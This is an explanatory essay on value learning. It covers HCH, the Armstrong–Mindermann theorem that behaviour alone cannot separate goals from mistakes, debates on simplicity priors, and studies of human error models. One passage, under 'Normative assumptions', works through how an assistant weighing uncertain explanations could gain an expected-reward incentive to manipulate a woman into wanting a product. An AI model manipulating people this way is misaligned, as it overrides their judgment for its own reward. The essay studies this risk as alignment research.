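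HCH also assumes that when Hugh's quick answer differs from the answer his copies reach together, the quick answer is the mistaken one. This is plausible for a long calculation, but groups of people often make decisions that none of their members would defend. A misleading argument that persuades one copy could also spread to others through the answers they exchange.

The method also assumes that people can divide hard problems into parts that someone can solve without seeing the whole, an idea known as factored cognition. Some problems may require understanding that takes months to build. Even when a problem divides well, a trained version can't be more capable than the model doing the imitating. Christiano guessed that a version based on imitation would probably not reach even the model's full ability. He was more hopeful about training the model to produce answers that the assisted person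 rates highly, but this also rewards answers that merely look good.

EleutherAI, a research group, tested factored cognition on a small scale by giving the language model GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested expressions and comparing step-by-step solutions with direct answers.

| Depth of nesting | Correct, step by step | Correct, direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% |
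| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% |

Dividing the work helped at every depth, and the relative advantage grew from about four times to about eleven. But accuracy fell sharply as the problems got deeper, because the final answer is right only if every step is right. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was poor at arithmetic, so these percentages are weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

Tests with people also gave mixed results. In one experiment, participants judged short arguments about film reviews, each seeing only one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. They could recognise some invalid arguments by finding implausible steps. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, people took turns working on maths problems. One participant recalled that a problem about prime numbers divided well because it clearly needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could program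 in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The discussion of the experiment describes it as a small data point that could not settle the larger question.

These tests bear on whether delegation can increase competence, which is only part of what HCH needs. Experimenters can check an arithmetic answer because they know the correct value in advance, but no one knows what Hugh would want after five years of thought, so an experiment can't directly check whether his copies have reached it.

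### Looking inside the brain

A person's behaviour might not reveal everything they value. Suppose a man wants to leave his family's business, but an inhibition stops the wish from affecting anything he says or does. The lookup table of his behaviour would be the same if he had no such wish. Studying his brain might reveal the wish.

Such cases are rarer than they first appear, because the table records what the man would do if his relatives had all died, if he were drunk, or if a stranger promised him complete secrecy. Most private wishes would show up in entries like these. The table would miss only a wish that had no effect on his behaviour in any possible situation, and it is debatable whether a system should act on it.

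Brain data could be more useful for explaining behaviour that the table already contains. A scan might show that the chess beginner never considered her opponent's reply before moving her knight. That would support the view that she overlooked the fork, but the inference relies on part of an error model, the reasonable assumption that people don't aim for results they haven't considered.

Other cases are less clear. A smoker who has decided to quit may light a cigarette while fully aware of that decision. A brain scan might detect both the craving and the resolution to stop, but it would not show which one is what the smoker wants. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* observed that anyone who looks inside the brain must first know how to interpret what they find, and Shah agreed. Brain data can rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour, but the solver still has to decide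 which processes in the brain count as goals.

### Whether a perfect version of the person exists

An error model compares what a person does with what the person would do without errors. Christiano doubted that this comparison always makes sense. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and it is not clear that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. He thought that if someone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which few people would want an AI system to pursue on their behalf. He thought advances in cognitive science were more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

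The Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, shows how this can happen. In its usual form, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

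No utility function over amounts of money can explain both choices. Let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let the utility of nothing be zero. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain million only if

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1)

which simplifies to 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5). But taking the chance of $5 million in the second choice requires 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), which is the opposite.

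The pattern may be a mistake caused by an exaggerated fear of the 1% chance of nothing. It may also reflect a reasonable wish for certainty, or a wish to avoid the regret of gambling away a sure million. A system would invest a person's savings differently depending on whether it corrected the pattern or respected it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational. Some participants changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

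Shah replied to the general doubt by supposing that every possible sequence of actions could be ranked from worst to best. If such a ranking exists, there is a utility function for which the top sequence is optimal, even if people's actual choices are inconsistent. Another commenter objected that this moves the difficulty to deciding what "best" means. Ranking the sequences would involve hard judgments, and the person ranking them could always worry about making a mistake by a standard that no one can properly describe. Shah acknowledged assuming that there is a best way to make those judgments, though he did not think it had to be independent of human judgment.

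Any reasonable approximation would solve the easy problem, so it doesn't require a complete ranking. Some mistakes are clear. Few people would doubt, for example, that the chess beginner would prefer to keep her knights. But if there is no fact about what a person would want without errors, there is also none about whether a system has served them better than they could have served themselves.

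## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The chess beginner's moves fit two opposite goals, and choosing between them requires an assumption about how she makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in two lines that the same is true of any agent. They also argued that a general preference for simple explanations is too weak an assumption to identify the agent's goal. Most of the later dispute is about this argument from simplicity.

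### Planners, rewards and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- The policy π is deterministic here, which simplifies the notation without affecting the results.
- The reward function R, which represents what the person wants, gives scores between −1 and 1.
- The planner p is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs, biases and blind spots.

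A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone who had goal R and planned according to p would do exactly what the person does. The observer knows π completely, as in the easy goal inference problem, and wants to find the right pair.

A planner has to return a policy for every reward function, including those the person does not have. The chess beginner's planner therefore specifies how she would play if she wanted to lose, or to trade as many pieces as possible. The observer sees the planner's output for only one reward function and doesn't know which one.

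### Every reward function fits every policy

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

To see what this means in the chess example, suppose that the beginner faces one choice with two moves, and that she always picks the dangerous square. Three compatible pairs are:

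| Explanation | Planner | Reward, safe square | Reward, dangerous square | Best move for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She tries to win and errs | Picks the lowest-scoring move | 1 | −1 | Safe square |
| She tries to lose and succeeds | Picks the highest-scoring move | −1 | 1 | Dangerous square |
| She wants nothing and moves by rote | Picks the dangerous square whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Either |

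If these are the only three reward functions, a planner assigns one of the two moves to each, so there are 2³ = 8 planners. For each reward function, exactly four of the eight give the dangerous square. An observer who considers all eight equally likely therefore expects the dangerous square with probability ½ whatever her goal is, and learns nothing about her goal from seeing her move there.

In general, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

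P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

This cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability assigned to each planner before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

### How badly an assistant can do

An assistant that doesn't know the person's goal might still look for a cautious policy that does reasonably well under all of them. A second theorem limits how well this can work. Write V for the expected total reward of a policy, and define the regret of policy π under reward R as the shortfall from the best possible policy:

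Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Then for any policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

So there is always some reward function under which the assistant's regret is at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies faulty reward signals. In one of its examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false readings come from the shower or from baking cakes.

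The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let R₀ be the reward function with the widest gap between the best policy's score, M, and the worst policy's score, m. That gap, M − m, is the worst possible regret. If the assistant's policy scores v under R₀, its regret is M − v. Under −R₀ every score changes sign, so the best score is −m, the assistant scores −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of M − m.

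In the chess table, the worst possible regret is 2. An assistant that always picks the safe square has a regret of 0 if the beginner wants to win and 2 if she wants to lose. One that tosses a coin averages a score of 0, so its regret is 1 in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal, which is true of an assistant that commits to the opposite of the beginner's real goal, but their theorem guarantees only half the maximum, which is exactly the coin-tossing assistant's regret.

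The bound describes the worst case but does not show that it is probable. Hardly anyone plays chess hoping to lose knights. But to use that fact, the observer needs a way to rank pairs by plausibility before looking at the behaviour.

### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Researchers usually get around results of this kind by giving simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The sensible explanation, "she wants to win and overlooks forks", is short, but a planner that moves by rote can be short too, because it can use the shortest program that generates her moves instead of a list of every move she would ever make.

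Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes one short instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Three pairs come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few lines to that program:

- The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action the person takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the highest score. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
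- The reward is −1 for whatever action the person takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the lowest score. Everything the person does is a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. An assistant that accepted the first could do anything. One that accepted the second would imitate the person, and one that accepted the third would avoid every move the person makes. With only one choice, the third pair looks like the sensible explanation, since both recommend the safe square. They differ in a second position, where the beginner captures an undefended queen. This is a good move under the sensible explanation but a blunder under the third pair.

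Simplicity also fails to settle the direction of a goal. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the scores before planning, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = π too, so the pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour as well as (p, R) does. It has the opposite goal, and describing it takes little more than two extra minus signs. Which of the two is shorter may depend only on convention. A programmer could describe a good chess player as maximising the value of the pieces kept or as minimising the value of the pieces lost. An assistant that treated the second value as a reward to maximise would try to lose pieces.

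Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not single out the sensible pair, because the rote pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs are slower, because the planner has to consult the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid this slowdown if the planner can read the reward function's program. Another suggestion is to require that the planner and the reward be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but someone could combine them, for example by using the rote pair in half of all situations and the second pair in the rest.

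### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove and what they argue

Their claims have different kinds of support. In the table, c is a number of bits small enough to count as negligible.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy | Proof |
| Some reward function gives any policy at least half the worst possible regret | Proof by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair | Proof, if the programming language can build them from any compatible pair in at most c extra bits |
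| Reversing the planner and the reward changes the length by at most c bits | Proof, under a similar condition |
| Reasonable programming languages meet these conditions | Informal argument |
| The sensible pair is much longer than the shortest compatible pair | Conjecture with informal arguments |

The conjecture matters because, if it is true, a preference for simplicity would favour degenerate pairs over the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "sensible" if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. They don't define the term formally, since a formal definition would probably come close to solving the whole problem. They give three reasons to think sensible pairs are long.

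One reason is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgments about rationality vary. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a pair that matches one group's judgments contains information about that group as well as about the person observed. The last reason is that people have long searched for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour without finding one.

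The proofs also leave a gap, because a difference of a few bits can greatly change a hypothesis's probability. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit. A degenerate pair 20 bits longer than the sensible one would be about a million times less probable, even though 20 bits is negligible beside the length of a program for a whole person's behaviour. So if the sensible pair happens to be the shortest, the prior might still favour it.

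### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended that possibility, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. If the shortest program for the beginner's moves applies the right planner to the right reward function, then any program for a degenerate pair would contain the right pair plus extra code, because it must also generate her moves. A search through programs from shortest to longest would therefore reach the right pair first.

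Kokotajlo pointed out that the three arguments for the conjecture do not rule this out. A person's goals and biases may be very complex because their behaviour is very complex, and the relevant question is whether some other program generates the same behaviour in fewer bits. The search failed, but physicists have not finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people conclude that those laws are not simple.

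Armstrong answered that the sensible pair not only generates the behaviour but also determines which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Unless there is a simple way to compute that extra information from the behaviour, the pair must be longer than a program for the behaviour alone. Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong was assuming the point in dispute. If the shortest program for the beginner's moves already consists of a wish to win and a blind spot for forks, then it identifies her mistakes without having to be any longer. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but thought it needed support, and took the absence of any known simple method as evidence against it.

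Kokotajlo also argued that the original reasoning proves too much. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and this division has degenerate versions too. For example, the initial condition could be an empty void, and the law could be a list of everything that happens afterwards. If degenerate pairs made simplicity useless for finding goals, they should also make it useless for finding physical laws.

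Armstrong's response was that physicists want predictions, and the observer of a person already has perfect predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* adds that if two theories of gravity make identical predictions, a physicist can use either one, regardless of which is more probable. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make identical predictions, but an assistant that acts on one may do the opposite of what the other recommends. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need the right laws to work out what would have happened under different conditions. That is a fair point about laws that merely list events. It is less convincing about reversed signs, because a physicist can flip two signs that cancel and get the same answers, whereas flipping the planner and the reward reverses the goal.

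The reply therefore weakens the conjecture but doesn't show that simplicity is enough. It requires that human brains apply something like a planner to something like a reward, and that people would endorse this division. Kokotajlo doubted both and expected the simplest account of a person to have many components, with room for debate about which ones an AI system should respect and which it should try to improve on.

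In one of his examples, a man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. He may care about them and have a separate excuse for each of these facts, or he may simply want people to think he cares. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would accept it. But both explanations assume that the man pursues some goal fairly competently. Nobody considers that he might donate by rote, which would also fit his behaviour.

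### What other evidence has to assume

Choosing a different programming language can make the sensible pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some language the sensible pair's entire program is the single character "0", while every rival is extremely long. Switching languages changes the length of a pair's shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone who chooses a language for this purpose must already know which pair is sensible. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the philosopher John Norton's general version of this point, that simplicity leads to the truth only when the language already makes the truth easy to express. A language with short words for "winning" and "overlooking" might well favour sensible explanations of chess, because its designers built their knowledge of people into it.

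To show how evidence from inside the brain could help, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are exact opposites in this hand. Suppose that she runs one of two programs:

- The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above 50%.
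- The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's confident behaviour, and calls if it is below 50%.

Both programs call the bet, but anyone who could read them would know which goal she had. Reading the program reveals her goal only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and nothing in a brain is labelled.

Evolutionary history might provide the missing account of human error. On one view, many biases are efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved, so a scientist could work out which planners evolution was likely to produce. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard in practice and, like Christiano, reject the assumption that people's goals are the same as evolution's.

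One objection is that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Almost anyone who watched the beginner lose her knights would conclude that she had overlooked the forks. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. People's agreement makes it plausible that a usable set of assumptions exists. Relying on those assumptions means treating shared human judgment as the standard, even where it is biased or differs between cultures. The assumptions are also hard to write in code, much as people recognise faces easily but struggle to program the process.

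### Recent work on identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if complete data would determine it. Economists who infer preferences from choices also have to ask whether those preferences are identifiable. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and give a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. If the beginner picks the dangerous square 80% of the time, that square gets a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 and the safe square gets log 0.2 = −1.61. Someone who chose each move with probability proportional to e raised to its reward would play exactly as she does. This is a probabilistic version of the degenerate pair in which she wants to do whatever she does.

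Even if the observer knows the planner, behaviour in a task with several steps leaves some ambiguity about the person's reward function. A reward function can add a bonus for arriving in a situation and subtract it when the person leaves. With suitable discounting the two cancel, so behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data from a single environment removes this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the person in two sufficiently different environments can remove it, up to a constant. This result, like Amin and Singh's, depends on knowing the planner.

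Economists usually assume part of the answer, such as that people's beliefs about the world are accurate, or that one action in each situation has a known reward. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while its estimates of the other rewards are false. In a study of professional tennis, the researchers instead assumed that servers want to win the game, and used the direction of their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. Assuming that the beginner wants to win would also solve the chess example, because her moves would then show that she overlooks forks.

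*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can sometimes recover the right rewards from several people's behaviour, even if none of them performs almost optimally. For each person, the researcher specifies an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal. The method keeps only the reward functions consistent with every limit.

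The declared limits can decide the result. Suppose the beginner and a strong player have the same goal, but the beginner always picks the dangerous square and the strong player always picks the safe one. Let the rewards of the two moves be non-negative and add up to 1. If the researcher declares a limit of 0 for the strong player and 1 for the beginner, the safe square must be worth at least ½. If the researcher swaps the limits, it must be worth at most ½. The conclusion depends on which player the researcher trusted, since the moves are the same in both cases. The guarantees by Kim and colleagues therefore require that the declared limits not exclude any of the right rewards.

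Another approach resembles Christiano's idea of practising on agents whose goals are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on behaviour paired with known rewards, then use it to infer the rewards behind new behaviour. The method came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. It needs no explicit theory of error, but the new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the examples, and someone must know the right rewards for those examples. This is realistic for a robot arm moving an object to a target, but much less so for a person choosing a career.

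Learning goals from people's comparisons of outcomes also requires a model of how they choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider two short clips of a car. In one, it speeds towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip. A system that assumes people add up the rewards within each clip would infer that scraping the wall is better than driving freely, while one that assumes people judge the quality of the decisions could avoid this mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on decision quality identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, but this model assumes that people can recognise good decisions.

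### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, that is, assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The observer cannot deduce these from behaviour. A preference for simplicity is too weak, and assuming that people are rational apart from random slips is too strong, because many human errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions between these extremes would make it possible to infer the rest from data. Language models are one possible source of such assumptions, because they learn from a great deal of writing about people's goals and mistakes.

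An assistant might try to avoid such assumptions by considering several explanations of a person's behaviour and weighing them by probability. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can give it a reason to manipulate people. A person's complete policy includes what they would do after being manipulated. If an assistant manipulates a woman into constantly buying a product, all of her behaviour fits both the explanation that the assistant has overridden her judgment and the explanation that she now really wants the product and is pursuing that goal rationally.

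Suppose the assistant gives the second explanation a probability of only 1%. If it leaves her alone, she gets a total reward of 10 under either explanation. If it manipulates her, she gets 9.95 by her original goals but 100 if the new want is real, because a wish to buy one product is easy to satisfy. The expected reward from manipulation is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.85, so an assistant that maximises expected reward will manipulate her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the incentive is even stronger when the person is already irrational, because taking control would also correct her mistakes.

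## Models of human error and what they buy

The most common normative assumption is that people usually choose what is best for them and otherwise make random mistakes. Researchers have also modelled particular biases, tried to learn people's mistakes from data, and added other information about which behaviour is better. These methods can produce systems that outperform the people they learn from, but they fail when the assumption behind them is wrong.

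### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality is the error model on which people choose better options more often, with random slips. If option a has value v(a), a person picks it with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(β · v(a))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches perfect rationality. With two options worth 1 and 0, a person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

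A system can invert this formula to infer a person's values from their choices. If someone picks option A 73% of the time and B otherwise, then at β = 1 the system infers that A is worth 1 more than B. It can then pick A every time and outperform the person, provided that the choices of B were mistakes.

Now suppose an office worker would enjoy tea more than coffee but pours coffee 70% of the time out of habit, because the coffee machine stands by the door. At β = 1, the formula implies that coffee is worth log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 more than tea. A system that acts on this estimate will always bring coffee, so the worker will get tea even less often than before.

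More data make the system more confident in its mistake. Suppose it compares two hypotheses, that tea is worth 1 more than coffee and that coffee is worth 1 more than tea. After ten cups, seven of them coffee, the odds in favour of coffee have risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. After 100 cups in the same proportions, they have risen by a factor of e⁴⁰, which is more than 10¹⁷.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Boltzmann model gets the best choices right if and only if the action a person takes most often in each situation is the best one. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The coffee drinker breaks this condition, and so does the chess beginner who moves her knight into a fork 80% of the time.

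Even when the system identifies the best option, it may rank the others wrongly. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a person picks them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The system correctly ranks the first option highest, but if that option becomes unavailable, it will choose the worthless one over the one worth 9. Skalse and Abate show that the system can recover the full ranking only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula, although it doesn't need to know β. The assumption that people act optimally is even more fragile, because any departure from it can lead the system to the wrong conclusion.

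### Modelling particular mistakes

Many mistakes follow patterns that psychologists have described. One is time inconsistency, in which people make a plan and abandon it when a temptation is near. A common model of this, hyperbolic discounting, divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 in 30 days is worth 100 / 31 = 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 110 / 32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and is worth 100, while the $110 is still a day away and is worth 110 / 2 = 55, so the person takes the $100.

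Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such patterns into a system that infers preferences. Their simulated agents look for somewhere to eat on a small map. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. Beth has similar tastes but foresees this, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Other agents may hold false beliefs, such as that a closed noodle shop is open.

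The system calculates how probable the observed route would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and weights each combination accordingly. Unless Alice acts very randomly, her route implies that she values the café more than the donut shop, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

In one test, an agent ate donuts on two trips out of three and took Beth's detour to the café on the other. The system gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split in such a small sample. A separate experiment gives better support because its 120 participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for routes like Alice's and Beth's.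 However, they had first seen trips that suggested a preference for the café.

The system's conclusion also depends on a judgment about which of Alice's wants matter. It treats what she wants from a distance as her real preference and her craving at the shop door as a bias. Someone who thought Alice was too strict with herself when she planned could instead treat the plan as the mistake, and her route would fit that view equally well.

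People also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan up to some limit, carries out whatever partial plan it has found, and then searches again. In one example, the agent's goal is a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer to the gem, without accounting for the two other keys it needs to collect, and never reaches it. The method still infers that the blue gem was the goal. Tan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than a standard inverse reinforcement learning method in a range of tasks, and that its inferences were closer to people's.

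This error model fits the chess beginner well. A player who wants to win but never considers her opponent's reply will keep losing knights to forks. But the researchers first give the system a list of possible goals and their probabilities. It can conclude that she wants to win partly because the list leaves out the goal of losing knights or gives it a very low probability.

### Learning the mistakes from data

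Because nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The impossibility theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so they tested two. One was that the researchers already know the demonstrator's goals in some tasks. The other was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which they built in by first training the network to plan like an optimal agent.

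Twelve simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, overcautious or prone to temptation, and half of them also made random slips. The system inferred each grid's rewards from the demonstrator's behaviour and then planned its own route. The table gives the reward the system earned as a share of the maximum, averaged over the demonstrators.

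| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Acts optimally | 67.0% |
| Is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Has a planner that the network learns from 7,000 tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Has a planner that the network learns, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Has a planner that the network learns, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed error models on average, but without a starting assumption it was almost useless for inferring goals. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, the version without a starting assumption predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal planning. A researcher who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred the wrong goals.

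Using a neural network to learn the planner also lowered performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, a system with an exact model of optimal planning earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the systems that learned the planner earned less than 90%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. A better network could reduce the loss, but the method would still have to assume that each demonstrator plans in the same way in every task. They call this assumption very strong, and a person may violate it by being overcautious with money but reckless on a motorcycle.

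### How accurate an error model has to be

Studies of this kind usually rely on simulated people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that to score a system's inferences about real people, experimenters would need to know what those people want, and they would have to infer that using their own assumptions about human error. With simulated people, they can set the goals and biases themselves.

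Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Seven of the eight could make a person's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the system had the right error model. Boltzmann slips are a simple example. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, however small the difference. At β = 1, a person who slips picks it 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and 95% of the time when it is better by 3, so an observer can estimate from the frequency of mistakes how much the person cares about the difference.

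Their driving simulation produced a similar result. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they valued speed. A short-sighted driver tried to overtake by going off the road if they valued speed highly, and merged if they didn't. With four possible sets of preferences, a blind guess would give the right one a probability of 25%. The system still gave it about 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, but about 50%, as a geometric average, after watching the most short-sighted one.

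The same systematic biases became very harmful when the system wrongly treated people as Boltzmann-rational. Its inferences could then be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they have not noticed a larger one further away. The Boltzmann system infers that the distant reward can't be much better. An approximate error model was often good enough to avoid this. If the system correctly modelled a person as short-sighted but got the degree wrong, it usually still did better than by assuming Boltzmann rationality.

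*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred goals. Its first theorem shows that, in any task with a continuous range of actions, a person's behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and the inferred reward could still be badly wrong. The proof constructs such a person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice.

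Their second theorem limits the damage under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make the person less inclined to choose it. If θ is the list of numbers that describes the person's true reward function and θ̃ is the system's estimate, then

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. With c = 1 and D = 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the error in the model halves this limit.

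D compares the person's behaviour with what the model predicts for someone who has the person's true goals, so nobody can calculate it without knowing those goals. For the coffee drinker, who really prefers tea by 1, the Boltzmann model at β = 1 predicts 73% tea, and the actual figure is 30%. The divergence is large, at 0.40. But a researcher who fits the model to the data will infer that the person prefers coffee by 0.85, and the model's predictions will then match the data perfectly, so the researcher can't detect the error from the fit.

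Hong and colleagues also tested their result on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the pad's position from their flights. As the researchers moved the system's model of the players from near-optimal play towards their real behaviour, its estimates steadily improved. This is encouraging evidence about real human errors, but the system had to infer only a single number, and the researchers knew the answer.

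Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions, because a reward function and its exact opposite are close together if all the rewards are tiny. Their measure depends instead on how each reward function ranks policies. It is 0 when the rankings agree and 1 when one reward function is effectively the reverse of the other. No error model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward can guarantee an error below 1 on this measure, however small the departure from the model.

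That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure ignores the strength of preferences. Someone who barely prefers tea and someone who barely prefers coffee behave almost identically, so a small modelling error can cause a system to confuse them. The measure counts this as the worst possible mistake, although neither person would mind much.

Another of their theorems, about the discount rate, is harder to dismiss. The discount rate is the factor by which a reward's value to a person shrinks with each step of delay. If the system assumes even a slightly wrong rate, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, because the bonus for entering a situation and the penalty for leaving it, mentioned earlier, cancel out at only one rate. Suppose the system assumes a rate of 0.99, the bonus is 990, and the penalty one step later is 1,000. Then 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so the system has no reason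 to reject them. If the true rate is 0.98, they leave a surplus of 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

These are worst cases, and the theorems do not establish how often they occur. Skalse and Abate note that a system might avoid them by considering only some reward functions, such as those without large bonuses that cancel. This works only if the true reward is among those that remain, so it requires knowing something about what people want.

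### Adding rankings or noise

Another approach is to add information about which demonstrations are better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which learns from a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It has two steps:

1. Train a neural network to assign a reward to each situation, so that the total is higher for demonstrations with a higher rank.
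2. Train an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise this learned reward.

For the first step, T-REX uses the same formula that turns people's comparisons of chatbot responses into a reward model, scoring each demonstration by its total reward. The ranking rules out some of the degenerate explanations from the impossibility theorem, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which would make every demonstration equally good.

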